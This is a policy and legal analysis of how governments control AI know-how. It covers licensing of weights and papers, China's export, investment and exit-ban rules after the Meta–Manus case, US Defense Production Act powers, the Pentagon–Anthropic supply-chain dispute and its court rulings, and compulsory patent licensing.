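Mark and Scher likewise advise lawmakers to assume strong protection, and set out what courts have required of licensing schemes that affect speech. Officials need clear standards for granting or refusing a licence and must decide promptly. Applicants must be able to go to court, where the government must justify a refusal. A court might not insist on these safeguards if it found that a scheme applied regardless of the content of speech, but lawmakers can't count on that.

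The June letter to Anthropic would not have met most of these requirements because it set no standard or deadline. The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to meeting them, but the American AI Security Act has no reported way for a developer to challenge the result.

Prompt review is harder to provide for model weights than for the films and parades that produced many of these rules. A film shown because a censor missed a deadline usually does limited harm, but if the NSA misses a deadline and a developer publishes dangerous weights, nobody can recall them. A scheme could let officials ask a judge for a short extension when they have specific evidence of danger, instead of letting them extend the review themselves.

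The government would have a reasonable chance of defending such a scheme. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher infer that courts might accept limits on releasing a model that could help terrorists make biological weapons, though they expect courts to be more sceptical about the danger of people losing control of an AI system.

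Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) objects that the June 2 executive order's promise not to require licenses for the "publication" of models is empty if officials can impose severe restrictions after a model is released. A formal scheme with clear standards could be safer for researchers who publish weights than that promise.

### One paper on cheaper training

Suppose a privately funded researcher at an American university finds a way to train a model with half the usual computing power and plans to post a paper online. If the computing power needed for a given ability is already falling threefold a year, her method is worth about seven and a half months of ordinary progress. If it is falling tenfold, her method is worth less than four months. By blocking the paper, officials could keep rivals at most that far behind, and only until someone else found the method.

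The table shows what officials could do at each stage.

| Stage | What officials could use | What she could do |
|---|---|---|
| Applying for money | A grant term that lets them block papers | Refuse the term or stay with private funders |
| Finishing the draft | A request to wait or leave out details | Decline, or agree to a short delay |
| Filing for a patent | A secrecy order | Petition against it and claim compensation, or avoid filing at all |
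| Sending the draft abroad | An export licence, if she has given up her freedom to publish | Accept no limits and record that she intends to publish |
| Preparing to post | A court order against publication | Make the government prove direct and immediate harm |
| After posting | Nothing that would recall the paper | Continue the work |

The patent application is the riskiest step for a university researcher who wants to publish. Many universities apply for patents on their researchers' work, and hers might file before she posts her result. If the government then issued a secrecy order, she could not publish while she challenged it. She could argue that an order on a private invention is a prior restraint, but her result would no longer be new by the time she made that argument.

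If the university doesn't file, officials may not learn about the paper in time to act. No agency routinely sees privately funded papers before they go online, and a researcher may post a paper within days of finishing the draft. To intervene, a government would probably need a warning from someone or a new law requiring researchers to report certain results. Such a law would itself burden speech.

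If she worked for an AI company instead, her employment contract would probably let the company forbid publication, and the company would have a strong reason to keep a cheaper training method from competitors. The government might not need to do anything. If the company did want to publish, officials could ask it to wait, and it would find that request harder to refuse than a professor would because it depends on government contracts and export licences.

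She might also want to release the weights of a model she had trained with the new method. The government would have a better case for restricting these, because courts are more likely to accept limits on weights than on a paper. But if it restricted only the weights, other developers could still read her paper and train their own models.

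## Stopping know-how from leaving with people and company sales

A researcher can take an unpublished training method to another job. Even if a government stops a company's files from leaving the country, it may lose the same knowledge when an engineer resigns or a foreign buyer acquires the company. Tacit knowledge is especially hard to control without restricting the people who have it.

Buying a company transfers more than hiring one person does, because the buyer gets the code, the people who wrote it and a team that already knows how to work together. The seller's government can sometimes undo the purchase, but the buyer's engineers keep what they have already learned from the seller's staff.

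In 2026 China tightened its controls on people and on company sales, partly through published law and partly, according to press reports, through private instructions to individuals.

### China's technology catalogue

China's basic rules are the technology import and export regulations issued by its State Council, *中华人民共和国技术进出口管理条例* (2001). They let technology cross the border freely unless another law or regulation restricts it. The main exceptions are in a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence.

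The regulations treat a transfer of technology abroad as an export whether it happens through trade, investment or technical cooperation, and whether it involves patents, trade secrets or technical services. Selling a company to a foreign buyer can therefore count as an export if the buyer gets a listed technology in the deal.

In 2020 China added recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what each user sees next, to the catalogue. The US government was then pressing ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app's American business. ByteDance could still offer a buyer the brand and the user accounts, but it now needed Beijing's permission to include the algorithm, which accounted for much of the app's value.

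A catalogue works best for technologies that officials can describe in advance, and a team's skill at building a new kind of product is harder to describe. Still, the additions China's ministries proposed in October 2026 would extend the catalogue to much more of the AI industry.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, software that carries out tasks with little human input. Its Chinese parent company, Butterfly Effect, raised $75 million in May 2025 in a round led by the American investor Benchmark. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), the company then closed its offices in China, laid off staff and moved to Singapore, a move that also avoided American limits on investing in Chinese AI firms.

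Accounts differ on how much of Manus remained in China. *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*, in International Business Times UK, cites the *New York Times* in reporting that the development teams were in Beijing and Wuhan at the time of the sale. But *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, in China's state-run Global Times, cites media reports that the company had kept only core technical staff and ended its operations in China.

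Meta announced the purchase on December 29, 2025, reportedly for about $2 billion. Beijing began investigating in January. On April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, announced that the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks had prohibited the deal and ordered the parties to undo it.

*China blocks Meta's acquisition of Chinese-founded AI startup Manus* (Liu, 2026) reports Meta's statement that the purchase "complied fully with applicable law". The commission's statement was brief, so outsiders have had to infer why a Chinese review applied to a Singapore company. The law firm Freshfields infers that officials looked at where Manus developed its technology and how it moved abroad, rather than where it was registered. This explanation fits the facts, but it is one law firm's interpretation of a single case.

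The separation took about four months. By June, Meta had cut Manus off from Meta's data systems and told staff to phase out the product, while the founders sought $1 billion to buy the company back, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). In August, Manus said it would delete some user data created since the day Meta announced the purchase (AsiaOne, *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds*, 2026). On September 1, it announced that it was independent again, with its founding team in charge. Weeks later, it was assembling a team to build products for China, according to Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*.

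Beijing reversed the sale, but it probably didn't recover all the know-how. Manus's executives had joined Meta soon after the announcement, and Meta had built the technology into some of its own products. Deleting user data doesn't erase what Meta's engineers learned in those months.

The order may have been more useful as a warning. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that a person briefed on the decision told the *Financial Times* that Beijing mainly wanted to deter similar deals and gain leverage before a summit with President Trump. The same person doubted that anyone could easily undo a completed deal, but that was too pessimistic.

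### New rules on moving a company abroad

The Manus order stopped a sale after the company had left China. A new Regulation on Outbound Investment, in force since July 1, 2026, lets officials act earlier, when a company moves abroad. The State Council approved the regulation ten days before the Manus order, so officials were already working on the wider problem.

According to Freshfields' *PRC's First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026), putting Chinese technology into a holding company in Singapore or the Cayman Islands is now itself an outbound investment. If the technology may affect national security, officials can review that transfer as well as any later sale. They can also order the parties to undo a completed transaction.

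The regulation covers individuals in China as well as companies. Mayer Brown's *China Issues New Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) warns that even a founder who isn't a Chinese citizen could come under it by spending enough time in China running the business.

Article 13 bars investors from getting round China's export controls by posting engineers overseas, giving technical guidance across the border or arranging training abroad. Mayer Brown says some Chinese investors had treated these activities as a legal grey area. But the article applies only to technology that China already prohibits or restricts, so its reach depends on what officials put in the catalogue.

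The security review has no such limit, because it covers any outbound investment that "may affect national security". When both law firms wrote in June, officials had not yet said which deals would need a review or how long one would take.

Beijing has also reportedly begun requiring approval before American investors can put money into large Chinese AI companies, including ByteDance and Moonshot. International Business Times UK cites another outlet for this, so it is less certain than the published regulation.

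### Exit bans and travel approval

The investment rules don't stop an engineer from resigning and flying abroad, but a second regulation, State Council Order No. 841, can in some cases. Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other central departments may bar a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if they have broken export-control, technology-trade or other rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security (Sinocism, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026, an edited machine translation). This ban has no stated time limit, while two other kinds of exit ban in the same article last between six months and three years.

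Chinese officials said they were responding to people who left in breach of the rules and then illegally transferred technology abroad, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (*中國出入境新規9月15日實施 涉管制技術者難出國門*). Xinhua's official English announcement, *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), focuses on travel safety and doesn't mention the technology clause.

Specialists disagree about how far the clause goes. Song and Guan (2026), writing for the law firm Han Kun, say that officials can restrict people only for an actual violation, not solely because of their occupation or employer. In *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that follows trade controls, reads the clause as allowing exit bans on anyone who may threaten national security, even without a breach of export-control law.

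The wording favours Song and Guan, since the clause starts from a violation, but "other" rules could mean almost anything. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore says only actual cases will show outsiders how China uses the power, according to The New Indian Express's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

A person under an exit ban is supposed to get written reasons and be told how to challenge it. Officials can skip this if notice might affect national security or a criminal investigation. The technology clause exists to protect national security, so that exception could apply to many of the people banned under it.

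China reportedly used exit bans in the Manus case well before the new order took effect. The *Financial Times* reported in March that officials had barred two co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country during the investigation. If the report is correct, the bans would help explain why the sale failed, because Beijing had far more power over two founders inside China than over Meta.

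It is unclear how much legal authority such bans had. Song and Guan point to an older exit law that already allowed the bans, but a Taiwanese official, Shen Yu-chung, says the new rules "legalize" border practices that previously had no legal foundation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026). Taiwan's government has its own dispute with Beijing over the rules, because Beijing regards Taiwanese people as Chinese citizens.

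Other reported travel limits don't depend on any violation. In May, Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before going abroad. Previously, some engineers only had to report their trips. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, officials choose people for their importance to the country rather than just their seniority or employer (The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). In 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that top researchers had been advised to avoid visiting the United States.

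By late September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). This report and the earlier one are consistent, but both came from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, and the industry ministry did not respond to either.

If Song and Guan read Order No. 841 correctly, it can't be the legal basis for these approvals, because an engineer who wants to attend a conference has broken no rule, and neither has her child. An informal instruction is also harder to challenge than a published ban, because she may have no formal decision to appeal against.

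| Chinese measure | Form | How firmly outsiders know of it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology catalogue | Written law | Published |
| Review of outbound investment | Written law | Published, but without detailed rules as of June |
| Exit bans for breaking technology rules | Written law | Published, but its reach is disputed |
| Order to undo the Manus sale | Official decision | Announced, with little explanation |
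| Exit ban on Manus's founders | Reported decision | Liu, The Straits Times and The Decoder all draw on the *Financial Times* |
| Travel approval for AI staff and families | Reported instructions | Bloomberg's unnamed sources |
| Approval for American investment in AI firms | Reported instructions | Second-hand |

### Controls in the United States and allied countries

American export law mainly controls what foreign staff can learn. Under the deemed export rule, an AI company in California may need a licence before it shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer on a work visa.

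Freshfields compares China's Article 13 with this deemed export rule, but the American rule applies when a foreigner learns something in the United States, while Article 13 applies when an investor uses staff to take technology out of China. The American rule also leaves a foreign engineer free to resign and go home, though export law would still apply if she passed on controlled technology there.

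The rule gives employers a reason to keep some foreigners off sensitive projects or not to hire them, which can hurt employers in a field that recruits worldwide. The June order against Anthropic went further and shut the company's own foreign engineers out of its newest models.

Governments can act earlier by refusing student visas, but this means judging people years before they know anything worth protecting. A rejected student can also study in another country, and will probably be less inclined to work later in the country that refused the visa.

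Western governments also restrict who can own companies. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, British ministers can block a purchase or undo a completed one, much as China did with Manus. Limits on outbound investment stop a country's investors from helping a rival's companies with money, advice and contacts. The United States, the European Union and Japan have introduced controls on capital flows, according to Caixin Global's *The Geopolitics of Capital and China's Outbound Investment Overhaul* (2026).

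Manus's move to Singapore shows how a company can escape rules that depend on where it is registered. China now also looks at where a company's technology came from, which makes evasion harder. But buyers then have to investigate a company's whole history, and a sale that looks entirely foreign may still need Beijing's approval.

### Whether the limits keep know-how at home

Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, said after the Manus order that founders would now know that "if you start in China, you stay in China". Beijing may welcome that conclusion, but founders with global ambitions could decide not to start in China. Liu cites analysts who warned of this before the order.

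Travel limits give individual researchers a similar reason to leave. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* suggests that engineers may leave before they become important enough for the list, and that Chinese researchers abroad may decide not to return. These predictions are plausible, but the effects haven't been measured and would be hard to measure, because researchers who stay abroad rarely have to say why.

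The case for limiting researchers' travel is that a few people may hold most of the know-how. Companies appear to believe this. Tom's Hardware reports that Meta offered some experts bonuses of $100 million, and that one founder claimed to have received an offer of $1.25 billion over more than four years. If a few researchers do hold most of the know-how, a government could protect much of its industry's knowledge by restricting only their travel.

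A short list would do less harm than a general ban, but while it could keep today's leading researchers, it could also drive away some of those who would have replaced them. Officials can add people only after noticing how important they are, so ambitious younger engineers who see the restrictions coming can leave before they are listed.

Travel limits also don't stop people from sharing know-how from inside the country. An engineer in Hangzhou can explain a method over a video call or put a file on a foreign server. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether conversations, remote access and cloud storage could count as technology transfers. Travel limits do more to prevent the engineer from moving permanently to a foreign competitor and helping colleagues there every day.

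The right length for a restriction depends on what officials want to protect. A secret training method may lose most of its value within a year or two as rivals find their own improvements, so a temporary limit on joining a foreign competitor could protect it while burdening the researcher much less than an exit ban with no end date. An open-ended ban makes more sense if officials want to keep her future work in the country, but that goal is much harder to justify because she has not yet produced anything for an export rule to control.

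## Making firms hand over models and information to the state

Limits on travel and company sales keep know-how inside a country, but they don't give it to the government. To get it, officials may demand documents, test results, access for their own evaluators, priority access to a product, or a product modified to suit them. These demands get harder to enforce in roughly that order, because each requires more from the firm. A company can send a file in an afternoon, but retraining a model takes skilled staff who may object to the job, and officials would struggle to tell whether the staff had done it well.

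American officials have used or threatened to use one law, the Defense Production Act, for demands at both ends of this range.

### Documents and test results

Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from companies about industry's ability to meet defence needs. President Biden's 2023 order used that power on AI developers. Companies that were training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or planned to, had to tell the government, explain how they protected the model's weights and report the results of their safety tests. The requirement lasted until January 2025.

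The reporting duty gave officials information but no power to stop a model. It also depended on a broad reading of Title VII, because a safety test of a commercial chatbot reveals little about whether industry can supply the military. The government could answer that a model able to help with weapons or cyber attacks matters to defence whoever its customers are. Trump repealed the order before a court had to decide the question. Executive Order 14409 offers officials early access only on a voluntary basis, so it doesn't replace the old duty.

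Some states now require their own reports. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Neither state gets the model itself, and the incident reports can only help prevent later incidents.

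Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has let the European Commission demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, restrict their sale in the EU and impose fines. The Commission made its first binding requests that month.

### Access for evaluators

Officials who rely on documents see only the tests that a developer chose to run and write up. Evaluators with access to the model can run other tests, but if they use the ordinary service, they see only the answers that get past the safeguards. Evaluators who have the weights can remove the safeguards and measure what someone who stole the model could do with it.

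Evaluators can miss a problem even with good access, as the US government's early testing of Fable 5 showed. The power to evaluate models is therefore more useful if officials can examine a model again after its release, as the Commission can.

The Commission can back its demands with a fine of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With turnover T, the cap is

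cap = max(0.03 × T, €15 million).

A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to 3% of that, or €600 million. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed limit of €15 million applies, and it is a larger share of a smaller developer's turnover. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, it is 15%.

A large developer might accept a €600 million fine to protect a secret worth billions. But if it earned a quarter of its €20 billion annual revenue in Europe, a sales ban there could cost it €5 billion a year. The power to restrict a model's sale is probably the stronger threat for the biggest companies, though using it would also take the model away from European customers.

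These powers exist to check whether developers follow the AI Act. They don't entitle a government to use a model for its own purposes, so they would not have given the Pentagon what it wanted from Anthropic.

### Priority supply

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the government obtain products for itself by placing priority orders, which suppliers must generally accept and fill before their other orders. It also lets the government allocate scarce materials and services. If an AI company ran short of computing power, for example, a priority order could make it serve the military before its commercial customers.

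Presidents have used the Act for much more than wartime production. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that administrations of both parties have used it to subsidise favoured industries under an ever-broader definition of national defence. On October 22, 2026, Trump invoked part of the Act to offer financial incentives for oil production, pipelines and fuel storage, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

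The oil memo shows that the Act was still in use in late 2026, but the memo relied on the power to pay companies rather than to compel them. Congress has usually renewed the two powers together, so the priority power was probably also in force. Frequent use of the subsidies is weak evidence of how a court would treat a disputed order. Lawyers writing for Mondaq note that the allocation power in Title I has been largely untested since the Korean War.

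### The Pentagon's demand for Claude without restrictions

The Defense Department already had access to Claude when it threatened Anthropic, and the dispute was about the terms on which it could use the model. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the department also had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The department gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months.

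In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, which barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without adequate human oversight.

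Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, 2026, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to reconcile designating a company a supply-chain risk with declaring it essential to national security.

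Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with the company. Because Hegseth excluded Anthropic rather than compelling it, no court had to decide whether the Defense Production Act authorized what he had threatened.

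The department's best argument is that a supplier shouldn't decide what the military does, because Congress, the courts and the chain of command already hold the armed forces to account. The lawyers at Mondaq accept that a supplier's contract is a poor substitute for that oversight. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. That also raised a practical worry, because a commander can't rely on reaching a supplier in the middle of an operation.

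Anthropic's case was mostly about what Claude could do reliably. Amodei told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also warned that officials who used Claude for surveillance could collect more about Americans than they intended. He thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address, so a promise to obey the law would protect people less than it seemed to.

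Anthropic had a stronger case on weapons than on surveillance. It knew how its model failed, so the department had good reason to listen, even if it later chose to take the risk. On surveillance, the company largely objected to a gap in the law, which is normally for Congress to fill. But a firm can usually decline to sell on terms it dislikes, and Hegseth said he had many other vendors. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to one of them.

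OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal respected a ban on domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. According to Mondaq, OpenAI built protections into its technical systems and arranged for its staff to work alongside government staff, rather than seeking contractual bans. If those protections work, the department objected less to the limits than to a supplier's insistence on controlling them by contract. Amodei called the reported measures "safety theater" in a memo to his employees, but he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's deal.

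### Whether a supply law can change a product

If Hegseth had invoked Title I, he could have ordered Anthropic to serve the department before its other customers. That order would have been the easiest to defend in court but would have achieved little, because the department already had the model.

An order to supply Claude without the two restrictions would have gone further, but Anthropic's engineers would not have had to change anything to comply. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the usage policy for defence work was purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce it through the software or see how the department was using the model.

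A legal duty to supply a product doesn't obviously include a duty to supply it on the buyer's terms. The Commerce Department's rules on priority orders let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government could have replied that the exception is meant for ordinary commercial terms, not for limits on military operations. It could also have tried to change the rules, since they are regulations rather than a statute.

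Deleting the clauses might still not have given the department what it wanted. Anthropic trains Claude to follow certain values, so the model can refuse a task that the contract allows. The company might have had to train a new model to remove those refusals. The lawyers at Mondaq argue that taking out such safeguards produces a fundamentally different system, whose behaviour in dangerous settings is hard to predict. They seem to overstate the difficulty, because Anthropic had already adapted a model, Claude Gov, to national security work, although it did so willingly.

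An order to retrain Claude would have been the hardest to defend. The same Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply, and a model that nobody has trained seems to qualify. The president also couldn't easily fill a gap in the Act by declaring the work necessary for defence. The *Mondaq* lawyers cite *Youngstown*, a 1952 Supreme Court case that limits what a president can do without authority from Congress or the Constitution.

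The Act therefore looks strong enough to make a firm supply an existing model, but it is doubtful as a way to change the terms of use and weak as a way to force a redesign. A new statute could give the president clearer authority, but it couldn't make reluctant engineers do good work. If they made the model less reliable, through carelessness or because the task was difficult, the department might not find out until it used the model.

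### The two designations and the court rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in different courts. It won its challenge to the first in August and lost its challenge to the second in September.

The first law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. It defines the risk as the possibility that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She reasoned that the law is aimed at covert acts, and Anthropic had openly refused a contract term.

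Lin also found that the department had skipped required steps. The law requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but the record contained no discussion of any. The department's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

His four-page memo was ready one business day after Hegseth ordered the designation. In it he warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations. The department later dropped that claim. By then, no one disputed that Anthropic couldn't access, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. On March 4, the day after Hegseth finalised the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the stated reasons were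 a pretext and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment.

Lin also found Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic unlawful, and the government conceded that no statute authorised it. Anthropic had given unrebutted evidence that reinstating the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. She did not order the department to keep buying Claude, and said it could still end its contracts lawfully.

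The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm.

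The majority considered the department's fear reasonable because Claude had refused some requests at one agency and Anthropic had questioned a military operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read this law, like the first, as requiring malicious intent.

The evidence looks weaker in Lin's account. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The questioning was one executive's comment to a software vendor, and Amodei told the department before the designation that he had no objection to the use. But the appeals court didn't require proof of sabotage. It considered only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable,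 and it gave him wide latitude on national security.

The courts also disagreed about whether Hegseth acted because of Anthropic's speech. The appeals court accepted that the company had engaged in protected speech, but found that he had acted because the contract talks failed, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Lin had found that the company's public criticism was the real reason. The different wording of the two laws can't explain this disagreement, because it is about motive.

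| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier intend harm? | Yes, according to Lin | No, according to the appeals court's majority |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Designation upheld, September 25, 2026 |
| Status in November 2026 | Blocked by a permanent injunction | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

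On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

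Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks one is likely here because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. That is a small sample, though the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling also help Anthropic.

The government's claim that nothing broad is at stake is hard to accept. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). That worry applies to every advanced model, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box". The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics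 company would become a supply-chain risk by refusing to send its staff into a war zone without enough protection.

While the ruling stands, the department can tell contractors in writing to stop using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. The designation takes away the version of Claude the department had without giving it an unrestricted one. It may be more effective at pressuring other developers, who now know that refusing a contract term can cost them far more than the contract.

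### Defences open to the owner

A developer can argue that the demanded information is a trade secret, meaning it is valuable because competitors don't know it. This is rarely grounds for refusing a lawful demand altogether, but it is a better reason to narrow the demand or control who sees the information. For instance, a regulator checking whether a company tested for cyber abilities needs the test results, but probably not the full training recipe.

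A firm could also claim money under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the American government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. A priority order partly avoids this problem because the government pays for what it buys. A demand for a copy of the weights without payment would raise it directly. The amount would be hard to settle, because the developer would keep its own copy and could go on selling access. The developer might lose little more than a licence fee if the state's copy never leaked, but it could lose much of the model's value if a competitor obtained that copy.

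Compensation also arrives late. The couple who sued over a secrecy order waited a year for their settlement, while a leading AI model may be out of date within months. A developer that fears a leak has more reason to ask a judge to limit how the government handles the weights, before handing them over, than to rely on payment afterwards.

Firms can also defend themselves on free speech grounds, but this defence is weaker against a duty to report facts to officials in private, such as how much computing a model used, than against a duty to publish opinions about a model's dangers. The lawyers at Mondaq suggest that an order to retrain a model could also raise First Amendment problems, because a model's trained values are arguably expressive choices. No court has accepted this argument against a redesign order, and a judge who saw the model mainly as a tool could reject it.

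Anthropic's successful speech claim in California was about retaliation, not compelled speech. A developer can claim retaliation even when its model isn't speech, but it needs evidence of the government's motive. Anthropic had an unusual amount of such evidence because Hegseth and Trump had attacked its views in public posts.

Developers can also object to how officials made a decision. Anthropic learned the basis for its designation only after it sued, and Lin held that the Constitution entitled it to notice and a chance to respond beforehand. The appeals court excused the lack of process under the other law because the matter was urgent, pointing to the war with Iran, which began within days. An emergency can therefore weaken this defence when the government is most likely to make a drastic demand.

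### Keeping what the state receives safe

If officials hold a copy of the weights, thieves can target their computers as well as the developer's. The safest arrangement is to leave the weights with the developer and let evaluators test what the model can do, either on site or through a special connection with the model's safeguards turned off.

This won't work for a military that has to run the model on its own classified systems. The department then needs to limit the number of copies, keep a record of everyone who uses them, and delete old versions. It also has to watch for misuse itself. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Claude Gov has a monitoring tool that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the tool can't block anything. Someone in the department therefore has to read the scores for the tool to be useful.

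Repairs are also slower than for ordinary software because Anthropic can't simply patch a deployed Claude model. It has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers then test before use. If someone finds a way past the model's safeguards, the department may have to keep using the flawed version for a while or switch it off. Developers should therefore be required to tell officials about flaws they find after delivery, and officials need a spare model to switch to.

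Test results and documents need protection from misuse inside the government. An official who reads one developer's training methods could later buy from, regulate or work for a competitor. Agencies can reduce this risk by separating evaluators from contract negotiators and temporarily barring evaluators from joining competitors. The Defense Department combined these roles when it let its chief negotiator with Anthropic write the risk assessment.

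## Making firms share technology with competitors and other countries

A government that orders a developer to share a model with competitors or other countries loses much of its control over where the technology goes next, whereas taking the model for its own use creates one more copy to protect. Governments have used such orders and bargains for decades with patents, factories and vaccines, but they have much less experience with anything like a trained model.

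### Ordering a patent owner to license

A government that grants a competitor a compulsory licence to a patent must follow Article 31 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. The competitor must normally have tried for a reasonable time to get a licence on ordinary commercial terms, though the government can waive this requirement in an emergency or for public non-commercial use. The patent owner keeps the right to use the invention and license it to others, must receive adequate payment, and can ask a court or another independent authority to review the decision.

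The conditions are looser when a court or agency has found that the owner broke competition rules. The competitor then doesn't need to have negotiated with the owner first, and it may export most of what it makes.

TRIPS has a procedure for compulsory patent licences but no similar one for trade secrets, which it requires members to protect. A government that wants a company to hand over secret training methods therefore needs a domestic law that authorises the order. A patent licence alone would not give a competitor the model weights, the data or the people who know how to make the method work.

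### What happened after AT&T opened its patents

Compulsory licences can still be very effective where patents are the main barrier to competitors. The best evidence comes from a 1956 settlement between the US government and AT&T, whose Bell System ran most American telephone services. Bell also made its own equipment through its subsidiary Western Electric and owned Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor.

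The government sued AT&T in 1949 to split off Western Electric. The Defense Department lobbied for AT&T because it relied on Bell Labs' research. The case ended without a break-up, but AT&T had to license its existing patents free to nearly anyone who applied and stay out of every business except telecommunications.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured what other inventors did with the 7,820 patents. A new patent has to cite earlier patents that it builds on, so they counted citations by other companies. They compared 4,533 Bell patents published before 1949 with about 70,000 patents from the same years and technology classes that had received equally many citations by then. The effect of the settlement is

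effect = (B₁ − B₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

where B is the average number of citations a Bell patent received each year, C is the same average for the comparison patents, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for 1949–54 and 1955–60. The second period starts in 1955 because AT&T had already offered compulsory licensing in 1954.

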